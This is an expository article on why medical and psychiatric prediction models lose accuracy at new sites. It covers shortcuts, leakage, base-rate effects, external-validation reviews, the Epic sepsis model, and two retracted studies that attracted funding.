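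The choice of cut-off affects how to interpret 0.54, the average score on a left-out trial. If 34% of patients reach remission, the probabilities are well calibrated, and the scores follow bell curves as above, a balanced accuracy of 0.54 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56 at the best possible cut-off and about 0.64 at a cut-off of 0.5. The models may therefore have ranked patients in other trials somewhat better than 0.54 suggests. The same correction applies to the cross-validated 0.60, which corresponds to an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70, so performance still falls when the models are tested on another trial.

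Chekroud's 2018 abstract used the 25% outcome and fits the example. The lowest cross-validated score was exactly 50%, the score a model gets by giving every patient the same label.

*Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* reports the same pattern in people at high risk of psychosis. In a second cohort, most of its models identified few of the people who later developed psychosis, although specificity was high and the AUC was above chance. The researchers suspect overfitting, but a cut-off set too high for a rare outcome would produce the same result.

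### Different measurements

A change in how symptoms are measured can lower a model's accuracy in the next trial by leaving its cut-off in the wrong place. For example, a model with an AUC of 0.70, fitted to a trial in which half the patients responded, has a balanced accuracy of 0.64 at a cut-off of 0.5. If staff in the next trial rate symptoms differently, and the model's score for every patient comes out one standard deviation higher, the AUC is still 0.70 because the ranking of patients hasn't changed. But sensitivity rises to 91%, specificity falls to 26%, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.59. If scores were two standard deviations higher, balanced accuracy would be 0.52.

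A new instrument rarely shifts all patients' measurements equally. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes a model that read three-dimensional eye scans and recommended whether to refer the patient to a specialist. It was wrong for 5.5% of test patients scanned on the original type of scanner and 46% of those scanned on another type. One network in the model turned the scan into a map of tissue layers, and another made the recommendation from the map. The developers retrained only the mapping network on scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3%. So the link between the state of the eye and the need for referral had carried over, and the failure came from the measurement.

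The evidence from brain scans is less direct. In *Generalizability of machine learning for classification of schizophrenia*, a model that distinguished patients with schizophrenia from healthy people had an accuracy of 0.73 in cross-validation but 0.55, not significantly above chance, at another site with a different scanner. After the researchers adapted the model using additional scans without diagnoses, accuracy rose to 0.70. These scans contain information about $P(x)$ but not about how scans relate to illness, so the improvement suggests that much of the loss came from differences in how the scans looked.

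The definition of an outcome can also change between studies. A widely used sepsis model sold by the records company Epic performed poorly in an outside study, and Lasko and colleagues attribute part of this to the study defining sepsis more carefully than Epic had. In routine records, two hospitals may use different codes for the same laboratory test, so a model that looks for one code misses results stored under the other.

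### A different link between predictors and outcome

A 1997 model of death from pneumonia shows how treatment can become part of the link between a patient's features and the outcome. Its training data came from hospital patients, among whom those with asthma survived more often than the others. Lasko and colleagues explain that doctors were more likely to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The model therefore predicted a lower risk for them. In a hospital that treated patients with asthma like everyone else, the model would still lower their predicted risk and rank some of the most endangered patients as the safest. The developers wanted to know which patients could safely go home, but the data included no patients who had been treated at home.

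The same problem arises with any condition that applies to every patient in a trial. Suppose a fact $z$, such as the minimum hospital stay, has the same value $c$ for all patients. The model's weighted sum then contains

$$\theta_0 + \theta_z c$$

which is one fixed number. Any value of $\theta_z$ fits the data equally well as long as $\theta_0$ makes up the difference. In the mislabelled trial, Canuso and colleagues kept every patient in hospital for at least ten days and admitted nobody with a history of treatment resistance. A model fitted to this trial can't estimate what either condition contributed to the 82% response rate.

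If a trial condition, such as long hospital stays, improves every patient's chances by a similar amount, the model's probabilities will be wrong in a trial without it, but the model will still rank patients about as well. If long stays help agitated patients more than calm ones, the model's weight for agitation is also specific to the trial, and the model will rank patients less well too.

The trial results suggest that the link changed. The teenagers were about as ill at the start as the adults in the larger chronic trial, yet 26% of the teenagers and 55% of the adults had a fall of at least 25%. Severity at the start can't explain a gap that large. Age may explain some of it, and so may other differences between the teenage trial and the adult trials. The data include only one teenage trial, so nobody can separate these effects.

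The link can also change when the biology and the treatment stay the same, if the studies differ in a characteristic that nobody recorded. Let $g$ be that characteristic. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g P(y \mid x, g)\,P(g \mid x)$$

Suppose 70% of patients with severe anxiety recover in group A and 30% in group B, while for patients with mild anxiety the figures are reversed. In a study where 80% of patients belong to group A, 62% of severely anxious patients recover and 38% of mildly anxious ones. In a study where 80% belong to group B, these figures swap. A model trained in one study to predict recovery from severity alone therefore ranks patients backwards in the other, even though the recovery rates within each group are the same.

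Brain-imaging research has found that models consistently fail for some people. In *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022) scanned people at Yale and measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. Their models used these measurements to classify people as high or low scorers on 16 cognitive tests. They tested each person with models fitted to other people, and repeated this 100 times with different training groups. The models beat chance on 14 of the 16 tests, with an average accuracy of 0.60 across all tests and scanning conditions.

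The models classified most people correctly nearly every time but misclassified a smaller group nearly every time. If the errors had been random, each person would have been misclassified about half the time. People misclassified in one scanning condition tended to be misclassified in the others, and tests of similar abilities produced similar lists of misclassified people. Greene and colleagues found the same in two public datasets.

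The models had learned a profile of the typical high or low scorer that combined ability with social and clinical characteristics. They misclassified people who didn't fit it, such as high scorers with the background of a typical low scorer. Models fitted to one dataset still beat chance on another, so a good result in a second study doesn't show that a model works for everyone in it. Accuracy would fall in a third study that recruited more people who didn't fit the profile.

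### Shortcuts

Pooling data from several hospitals lets a model compare conditions that are constant within each one, but it can also introduce shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. If the outcome is more common at one hospital, for example, anything that identifies that hospital helps to predict the outcome.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. In the pooled data, about nine in ten images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with one in five images without it. Predicting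 pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86.

The networks could do this sorting, since they identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of images. A network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.93 on held-back images from the same two and 0.82 on images from Indiana University, where 1.0% showed pneumonia. To test whether the difference in base rates caused the drop, the team resampled the training images. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-back images. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC rose on held-back images and fell in Indiana, so cross-validation on the pooled data would have favoured the network that did worse in Indiana.

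Covid-19 X-ray detectors are a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, many teams trained them on images of infected patients from one collection and uninfected people from another, so a model could infer the diagnosis from an image's source alone. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such detectors. They were almost perfect on held-back images from the same collections and much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers then mapped which parts of an image most affected the prediction. These included areas of the lungs, but also text and the left-right markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

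Both studies trained networks for a single task. Many teams now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge numbers of unlabelled images, and fit a small classifier on top. For tissue slides, pretraining on images from many hospitals hasn't removed the effect of the hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten publicly available models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre where a slide was made, partly because laboratories stain tissue differently. The models' output predicted the centre more accurately than the type of cancer.

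A model can encode the centre without using it to make a diagnosis, so this finding alone would not prove harm. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the mistakes of classifiers built on the models, and traced them to images of a different cancer type from the same centre.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, summarises the results of that study and a larger one. For nine of the ten models, the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy. Biological features outweighed the signs of the centre only in Virchow2, and only slightly. The larger study, by Kömen and colleagues, tested 20 models and found none fully robust. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' output for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy, even in combination.

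### Avoidable and unavoidable causes

Lasko and colleagues point out that these failures date back to the beginning of medical computing. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model linking symptoms to disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Researchers who tried again with three sites a few years later attributed the failure to differences in how often each symptom accompanied each disease, which in modern terms is a change in $P(x \mid y)$.

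Researchers can control some causes of failure, including overfitting, leakage, mismatched definitions and applying a model to the wrong question. Others, including differences in the causes of disease and in clinical routine, are built into the way hospitals produce data. A patient's record reflects what a doctor decided to measure, and when, as well as the patient's condition. A blood test ordered at the weekend may be a sign that someone was worried, whatever its result. Because hospitals differ in who orders which test, even a missing value can mean different things in two places.

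Lasko and colleagues object to treating shortcuts as cheating. A radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and uses the answer. An algorithm cannot distinguish patterns that come from the disease from those that come from the hospital, and both improve predictions where it was trained. They expect that removing every pattern that varies between sites would greatly reduce accuracy, because almost everything in a medical record varies, but they have not measured this. They believe the built-in causes are responsible for many failures, although they know of no experiment that measures how much each group of causes contributes.

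Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) warn in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* against blaming every failure on different data. Their example is a language model that searched biomedical abstracts for statements that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). On the test set, 62.5% of the statements it flagged were correct, but when experts checked 30 of its most confident findings in new abstracts, only 6 (20%) were correct. A simple set of rules, based partly on how far apart the protein names were in the text, reproduced most of the model's decisions. The researchers conclude that the model probably relied on such surface patterns, which the test set shared with the training data because both came from a random split of one collection.

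But their example doesn't rule out a change in the base rate. In the test set, 12.5% of the candidate pairs were true cases. If only about 2% of the pairs in the new abstracts were true cases, the share of correct findings would fall to 20%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Choosing the most confident findings should have raised that share, which counts in favour of their explanation, but they would need to know how common true cases are in the new abstracts to tell the two explanations apart.

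## How often do published models lose accuracy on new patients?

The closest parallel to the antipsychotic models comes from attempts to predict who will develop psychosis. The North American Prodrome Longitudinal Study (NAPLS) recruits people aged 12 to 30 who are at high risk, for example because they have mild psychotic symptoms, and follows them for up to two years. Most never develop psychosis. The study's second and third phases enrolled separate cohorts but took mostly the same measurements, so researchers can fit a model to one phase and test it on the other.

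Smucny, Davidson and Carter (2023), in *Are We There Yet?*, used data from the third phase, in which 62 of the 598 participants with complete data (10%) developed psychosis, or "converted". They gave eight algorithms the same eight predictors from an existing risk calculator, including age, a memory test, recent life events and the severity of delusions and suspiciousness. They fitted each algorithm to a random 90% of the data, tested it on the remaining 10%, and averaged the results over 100 such splits. The best algorithm, a random forest, had 90% accuracy, 79% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Logistic regression had 68% accuracy.

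The 2025 follow-up, *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning*, included the NAPLS investigators as co-authors. This time the team fitted the algorithms to the third phase and tested them on 596 people from the second, of whom 84 (14%) converted. The forest's accuracy fell to 77%, its sensitivity to 41% and its specificity to 83%. Predicting that nobody would convert would have been 86% accurate. The share of people flagged by the forest who converted fell from 92% in the first report to 28% in the second cohort.

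Accuracy and positive predictive value both depend on the base rate, so the AUC gives a fairer comparison.

| Algorithm | AUC, random splits of the third phase | AUC, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Single decision tree | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Nearest-neighbour method | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Neural network | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Boosted one-question trees | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.66 |
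| Naive Bayes | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Support vector machine | 0.67 | 0.59 |

With 84 converters, each AUC in the last column has a margin of error of about ±0.07, so the forest's lead over logistic regression in the second phase could easily be due to chance.

### Where the 90% probably came from

The first report's figures don't fit a group in which 10% of people convert. If $b$ is the share of converters among the test cases, then

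$$\text{accuracy} = b \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-b) \times \text{specificity}$$

An accuracy of 90% with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 96% requires $b$, the share of converters, to be about 35%. The team had added artificial converters, each a blend of similar real ones, because the algorithms otherwise tended to predict that nobody would convert. They describe this as 400% oversampling, meaning four artificial cases for each real one, which gives 310 converters and 536 non-converters, a share of 37%. At this share, the forest's sensitivity and specificity give exactly the published accuracy of 90%, positive predictive value of 92% and negative predictive value of 89%. The same share also reproduces the published figures for logistic regression. At the cohort's real base rate, the forest's positive predictive value would have been about 70%.

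The letter describes the artificial cases as training data, but judging from the arithmetic, they were almost certainly in the test groups too. About four in five of the converters in a test group would then have been artificial, and many would have closely resembled cases in the training data, which is the same leak as copying cases before the split. The changes in AUC fit this explanation. The three methods most able to memorise individual cases (the forest, the single tree and the nearest-neighbour method) each lost 0.27 or more, while logistic regression lost 0.02.

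Tyrone Cannon of Yale University, who helped build the risk calculator, criticised the artificial cases at the time in an editorial also titled *Predicting Conversion to Psychosis Using Machine Learning*. Cannon called their use in computing the scores "likely to be highly misleading", because about 15% of real high-risk patients convert, and thought the 90% accuracy was highly unlikely to hold in a real sample. This objection applies to the accuracy but not to the forest's AUC of 0.96, which leakage could explain.

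In the follow-up, the team suggests three causes: overfitting, the small number of converters, and significant differences between the cohorts on most predictors. The cohort differences are very unlikely to be the main cause, because logistic regression was tested on the same cohorts and lost almost no accuracy. The two forests may also have differed, since the follow-up limited each tree to a depth of two questions and the letter mentions no such limit. On balance, the case is stronger evidence that the first score was inflated than that a good model failed on new patients.

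### What the reviews count

Systematic reviews show that few published models are tested on new patients. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for models that predict either outcome from patients' records. Of the 167 models they found, only 14 (8%) had been tested on other patients, in a total of 29 external validations. The share was about a fifth in the review of 308 psychiatric models mentioned earlier, which covered every purpose from diagnosis to prognosis.

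The suicide models' overall median C index, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as the AUC, fell only from 0.82 in the studies that built them to 0.81 on outside patients. The figures for each outcome look different.

| Predicted outcome | Models built | Median C index when built | External validations | Median C index on outside patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 51 | 0.82 | 9 | 0.76 |
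| Non-fatal self-harm | 76 | 0.85 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Either | 40 | 0.79 | 13 | 0.85 |
| All | 167 | 0.82 | 29 | 0.81 |

Between development and validation, median accuracy fell by 0.06 for suicide and by 0.12 for self-harm. It rose by 0.06 for the combined outcome, although models should not be expected to perform better on unfamiliar patients. It rose because the two medians cover different sets of models, the 167 that researchers built and the 14 that somebody chose to test, several of them more than once. The overall median stayed flat largely because nearly half of the validations concerned the combined outcome.

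Reviewers usually also rate each study with PROBAST, a checklist for prediction models that covers participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A study with a serious concern in any one of these areas gets a rating of "high risk of bias". All 167 suicide models received that rating, as did 94.5% of the models in the wider psychiatric review. Diagnostic Imaging, a radiology publication, reports similar figures from a review of 555 artificial intelligence models that diagnose psychiatric disorders from brain scans. Of these, 83.1% were at high risk of bias and 71.7% had inadequate samples.

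A model with one of these ratings may still have a correct reported score. The most common fault in the suicide review, found in 92% of all the models and validations, was an incomplete evaluation, mostly because researchers had not checked calibration or had checked it incorrectly. A model with this fault may still rank patients as well as its developers report. Other faults raise the reported score. In 63% of the models, the developers had not fully allowed for overfitting, for example because they tested on the training patients or on a single random split.

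Some of the suicide models could not work in a clinic. Several teams used each patient's records up to the first suicide attempt, a date that nobody knows in advance. Others compared people admitted to hospital after an attempt with people admitted for other reasons, so their models apply to people who will be admitted to hospital, and doctors cannot identify those people beforehand. These models could still score well on a second dataset built in the same way.

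Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024), in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, reviewed studies that used outside patients to test models of how people with mood, anxiety or psychotic disorders fare in treatment. They found 28 such studies up to November 2021, and only two of them raised few concerns about methods or applicability. Pooling 28 models from 21 of the studies gave an average discrimination of 0.72, on the same scale as the AUC.

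The spread of results matters more than the average of 0.72. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further study's result would be expected to fall, ran from 0.46 (slightly worse than a coin toss) to 0.89 (very good). Patients' diagnosis explained differences between studies, but the number and type of predictors did not. When a study reported several models for an outcome, Burghoorn and colleagues used the best-performing one, so the average is probably slightly too high.

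Seyedsalehi and colleagues consider the C indices of suicide models comparable to those of models for cardiovascular disease, respiratory disease and covid-19. Heart researchers seem to retest their models more often. The cardiovascular data that van Amsterdam used to study case mix contained more than three external validations per model, compared with two per validated suicide model. The X-ray models that relied on shortcuts to detect pneumonia and covid-19 also did worse at other hospitals.

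### The Epic sepsis model

Most of the models in these reviews were never used in patient care. But hundreds of hospitals were using a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, whose software runs the records of a large share of American hospitals, before outside researchers had published a large test of it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the first version of the model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, closely related to the elastic net, and gave every patient a risk score between 0 and 100 that it updated throughout the stay.

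Epic's fact sheet for its sepsis prediction model gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at the standard alert threshold, caught 33% of the sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

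*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in later outside studies. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports average AUCs of 0.65 for sepsis, 0.70 for unplanned readmission, 0.76 for the end-of-life care index and 0.79 for sudden deterioration. All four were below Epic's own figures, and those for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care were also below the confidence intervals Epic had reported.

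Part of the gap in the sepsis model's accuracy arises because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the Michigan researchers said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders, a sign that staff already suspected an infection, as a predictor. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, which removes this advantage.

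*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model, which Epic released in 2022, on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. Clinicians did not see the scores. With the same scores and the same patients, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the study used.

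The second version replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. More importantly, each hospital system retrains the model on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The first version kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

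| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at a sensitivity of 60% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, but all four health systems, like Mass General Brigham, had retrained it on their own records. Each tested its own version on later patients from the same hospitals. The results show that a locally trained model can stay accurate over the following months, but they provide little evidence about how a model trained in Michigan would do in Georgia.

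The hospitals also needed different thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases. One had to flag scores of 14 and above, and another only scores of 37 and above. Using the second hospital's threshold at the first would miss many of the cases that a threshold of 14 catches.

The high AUCs are partly due to patients who are easy to classify. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission, and very few of these patients had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, where doctors most need help. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

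An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the pooled studies mostly concerned Epic's first-generation models, and pointed to the study by Wong and colleagues. That objection is fair for the product Epic now offers, but in August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version and 95 were using the second.

### Models that kept their accuracy

The NAPLS risk calculator, which supplied the eight predictors for the random forest, has held up much better than the forest. Its developers chose the predictors from earlier studies and did not try alternative models on their own data. They had about ten converters per predictor and fitted a Cox regression, a standard method for outcomes that take time to appear. The calculator's concordance, the equivalent of an AUC for such outcomes, was 0.71 in the second phase. Smucny and colleagues got 0.70 when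 they refitted the same regression to the third phase. Cannon, who is not a neutral judge of the calculator, says it has also kept its accuracy in several unrelated datasets.

However, Cannon's editorial puts its sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy at only 65% to 75%, and warns that its predicted risks shift with the base rate, so a threshold chosen in one cohort may not suit another. The editorial also reports that adding the change in one symptom over the first two months raised all three measures above 90%, but that result, like the forest's, had yet to be repeated in an outside dataset.

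The review by Seyedsalehi and colleagues found five suicide models that ranked new patients well by risk and gave roughly correct probabilities. One is OxMIS, which predicts suicide within a year in people with severe mental illness. Its two tests on new patients were the only ones in the review at low risk of bias. It overestimated risk for some patients with predicted risks above 5%, but only 1.3% of patients in the second test had predictions that high.

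The other four, by Simon and colleagues, predict suicide attempts or deaths in the 90 days after a visit to a doctor. Their probabilities were accurate for most patients, but the models of suicide death overestimated the risk by a factor of two to four for the 0.5% of patients with the highest predicted risk. At a new centre, one of the models underpredicted suicide attempts. The researchers improved it by recalibrating, which adjusts the probabilities to local outcomes without changing how the model ranks patients.

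A model can keep its AUC on new patients and still not be useful. Karvelis and colleagues describe a model that predicts self-harm and suicide attempts among 67,000 women with serious mental illness in the year after a general hospital stay. Its AUC was 0.73 on the patients whose data were used to build it and 0.71 on outside patients. They assume that 3.9% of such patients harm themselves or attempt suicide within the year and that doctors act on any predicted risk above 3%. The model would then find about three quarters of the cases, but only 6% of the women it flagged would harm themselves or attempt suicide.

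The remission models of Coutts and colleagues, which worked on both sides of the Atlantic, also worked with far fewer inputs. With eight or nine key variables instead of 91, balanced accuracy was 65.3% on data the team had not used before, from 284 patients in the American trial.

These models mostly predict from symptoms, personal history and routine records. The calculator and the model for women also started with modest scores, so they had little inflated accuracy to lose. It is less clear whether having few predictors helped. Among the suicide models with outside tests, the two with more candidate predictors than cases had a median C index of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the others, but two models are too few for a reliable comparison. The tests also rarely moved a model to another country, and 26 of the 29 suicide validations used American data.

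### Which models get a second test

Researchers don't choose models for outside testing at random, and this distorts every average in the reviews. One reason is that a team can test only the models it can run. Only 28 of the 167 suicide models (17%) came in a form that another team could use, and only 20 of the 106 based on regression had a complete published equation. The others may be worse, or their developers may have left out the numbers.

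If researchers prefer to test the better models, the average loss they publish will be too small. Suppose 100 models would each lose 0.02 in AUC on new patients and another 100 would each lose 0.14, for a true average loss of 0.08. If researchers test 12 models from the first group and 4 from the second, the average loss they publish is 0.05. Developers who test their own models also have a reason not to publish a bad result.

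Selection can also make losses look larger than is typical. Researchers tested Epic's model because hospitals were already relying on it, and they tested the NAPLS forest because 90% was far above what the same predictors had achieved before. An unusually high score is more likely than others to come partly from luck or error, so models chosen for their high scores tend to lose more than typical models. The size of a loss therefore depends heavily on how inflated the first score was. The forest lost 0.27 and logistic regression 0.02, yet they performed about equally well on the second cohort.

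For this reason, a model's score on outside patients is usually more informative than its loss of accuracy, and it also tends to come from better research. In the suicide review, 83% of the external validations had enough patients with the outcome, compared with 13% of the studies that built models. But external tests vary widely in difficulty. Burghoorn and colleagues count tests on later patients from the same data collection as external, along with tests on patients from another place or type of clinic, so their pooled 0.72 includes some fairly easy tests.

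The counts are also older than their publication dates suggest. Burghoorn and colleagues and Seyedsalehi and colleagues both stopped looking for new models in November 2021. Seyedsalehi and colleagues searched again in October 2024 for outside tests of the models already in their review and found six more articles. An unbiased estimate of the usual loss of accuracy would require testing a random sample of published models on the same new patients, but nobody outside the original teams could run that test for most of the suicide models.

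## What has been spent on models whose accuracy did not hold?

Wadduwage and colleagues warn in their January 2026 paper that a high score may lead researchers to invest millions of dollars in a direction that later fails. They don't estimate how much has been spent this way or name a case.

Retraction notices, a grant record and an official inquiry document three cases in which money was spent or patients were enrolled because of reported accuracy that did not hold. The cases involved a brain-scan test for suicidal thoughts, a cancer test based on microbial DNA, and a set of gene tests for choosing chemotherapy.

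### A $3.8 million grant for a brain-scan test

In October 2017, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study by Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University, David Brent of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues. They scanned 79 young adults while they thought about words such as "death" and "carefree". They excluded people whose scans they considered too noisy and ran their main analysis on 17 people who had had suicidal thoughts and 17 who had not. They fitted a model to 33 of the 34, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this for everyone. The model correctly classified 15 of the 17 people who had had suicidal thoughts and 16 of the 17 who had not, an accuracy of 91% (Retraction Watch, *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place*, 2023).

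Luck alone can't explain that score, because a coin toss gets at least 31 of 34 people right about once in 2.6 million attempts. The cause was the choice of predictors. The scans covered 30 words and about 25 brain regions per person, but the final model used only six words and five regions. In *Overfitting to ‘predict’ suicidal ideation*, Verstynen and Kording (2023) argue that the team must have picked these by checking which ones best separated the 34 participants, including the person left out each time. There are about 12 billion ways to pick that many words and regions. A stepwise search tries only a tiny fraction of them, but it adds one item at a time and keeps whatever raises the score.

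Verstynen and Kording then reran the team's classifier with and without the selection.

| Words | Brain regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The team's six | The team's five | 91% |
| The team's six | All | 65% |
| All 30 | The team's five | 59% |
| All 30 | All | 41% |

Only the last row is free of the selection problem. Its 41% is what you would expect from a model with no information, so Verstynen and Kording overstate the result when they call it "well below chance". With 34 people, coin tosses would score between 33% and 67% in 95 of 100 attempts. Leaving one person out of two equal groups also lowers the score a little, because the training data then contain one more person from the other group.

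This was a reconstruction, because the team had not shared the code for its selection step, but the team confirmed the flaw while revising its reply. The retraction notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), says that the predictors "were tuned to that particular dataset". According to Just, the main effect was still real and the error had only exaggerated it.

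By then, the US National Institute of Mental Health had already awarded $3.8 million over five years to build on the 2017 study, as *Carnegie Mellon, Pitt Receive $3.8M NIMH Grant To Diagnose Suicidal Thinking* (Rea, 2018) announced in August 2018. The grant record, NIH's *Imaging the Suicide Mind using Neurosemantic Signatures as Markers of Suicidal Ideation*, cites the 2017 study's 91% accuracy and calls the results "promising pilot findings". The team planned to study 500 people: 300 with suicidal thoughts, 100 psychiatric patients who had never been suicidal, and 100 healthy volunteers.

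The application also said that the model had classified "a second sample" with 87% accuracy. That sample was 21 of the people the team had first excluded from the same study. One of the journal's reviewers had noticed irregularities in this analysis and asked for a replication in new participants. The editor rejected the paper in July 2017 and offered to reconsider it if the team supplied one. The journal published the paper three months later, although the team had added no new participants. The documents that Retraction Watch obtained don't include a reason for the decision.

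The correction came too late to affect the grant. Kording emailed the team about the problem in April 2020, and the journal received the critique on 1 September 2020. The journal published the critique and the retraction on 6 April 2023, six days after the grant's recorded end date. More than half of the project period passed between the journal's receipt of the critique and its publication. At the fiscal year 2020 rate of $720,691 a year, funding for that time comes to about $1.9 million.

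The $3.8 million grant also had other aims, such as following participants for nine months to see whose suicidal thoughts or behaviour changed, so not all of the money was wasted. The same researchers have also published a larger study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026). It covered 89 people with suicidal thoughts and 65 without, and its accuracy was 57% to 61%, according to *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost. The team left out another 77 people, a third of those it scanned, because their minds had wandered during the task.

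Dolan calls the accuracy "moderate but reliable" but doesn't say which measure of accuracy this is. If it is plain accuracy, the result is almost uninformative, because labelling all 154 people as suicidal would be right 58% of the time. If it is balanced accuracy, the model may have detected a weak but real signal. Dolan does not say which grant paid for the study.

### A cancer test that worked on zeros

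*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) reported that traces of microbial DNA could reveal a patient's cancer. The study used 17,625 samples, covering 33 types of cancer, from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a US government database. It reported that most of its models were 95% to 100% accurate. It also reported that microbial DNA in blood plasma distinguished 69 healthy people from 100 cancer patients.

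Other researchers became suspicious when they looked at which microbes the models relied on. These included a virus known only from shrimp, which supposedly marked adrenal gland tumours, and bacteria known only from seaweed, which supposedly marked bladder cancer (New York Times, 2023). Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, then re-examined the data and found two errors.

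The first concerned the counts of microbial DNA. Nearly all the DNA in a tumour sample is human, so the original team removed the fragments it recognised as human and compared the rest with a database of microbial genomes. But it missed between 1.4 and 3.3 million human fragments per sample. Some bacterial genomes in the database contained mislabelled human DNA, and the database had no human genome, so leftover human fragments were counted as bacterial. The original study counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per bladder sample, and Gihawi and colleagues counted 36.

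The second error explains the near-perfect scores. Before fitting the models, the original team adjusted the counts to remove differences between laboratories, which also added information about the type of cancer. None of the 79 adrenal tumour samples contained any DNA from the shrimp virus, yet the adjustment gave 71 of them the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 samples from the rest of the database had a value that low. A model could therefore use this value to find most adrenal tumours.

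Gihawi and colleagues tested how far this went:

1. They kept only microbes that were present in fewer than 50 samples, and dropped every sample that contained any of them. This left 16,567 samples in which every count was zero.
2. They replaced the zeros with the adjusted values that the original team had computed for the same samples and microbes.
3. They selected the 12,803 samples from primary tumours and used the original team's code to fit models that distinguished each of 32 cancers from all the others.

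The median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity 0.90, although the raw data contained no information. For 14 of the 32 cancers, the AUC was at least as high as in the original study. Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly how the adjustment went wrong. Cross-validation could not have caught this data leakage, because the false values were in both the training and test groups.

Rob Knight of the University of California San Diego, one of the original researchers, co-founded Micronoma in 2019 to develop cancer tests from this work. TechNewsLit (2020) reported that the company was raising $3 million in its first funding round. By August 2023, it had raised $17.5 million from private investors, according to The New York Times. In January 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration gave its lung cancer test a designation that speeds up development. The company's chief executive said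 the criticism had not changed its plans, which included a clinical trial starting in 2024.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, more than four years after publishing it, with the agreement of all its authors. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024) reports that it had been cited 610 times. Knight's group had defended the paper's conclusions in a separate paper four months before the retraction, but expert reviewers who considered both sides told *Nature* that the evidence no longer supported those conclusions.

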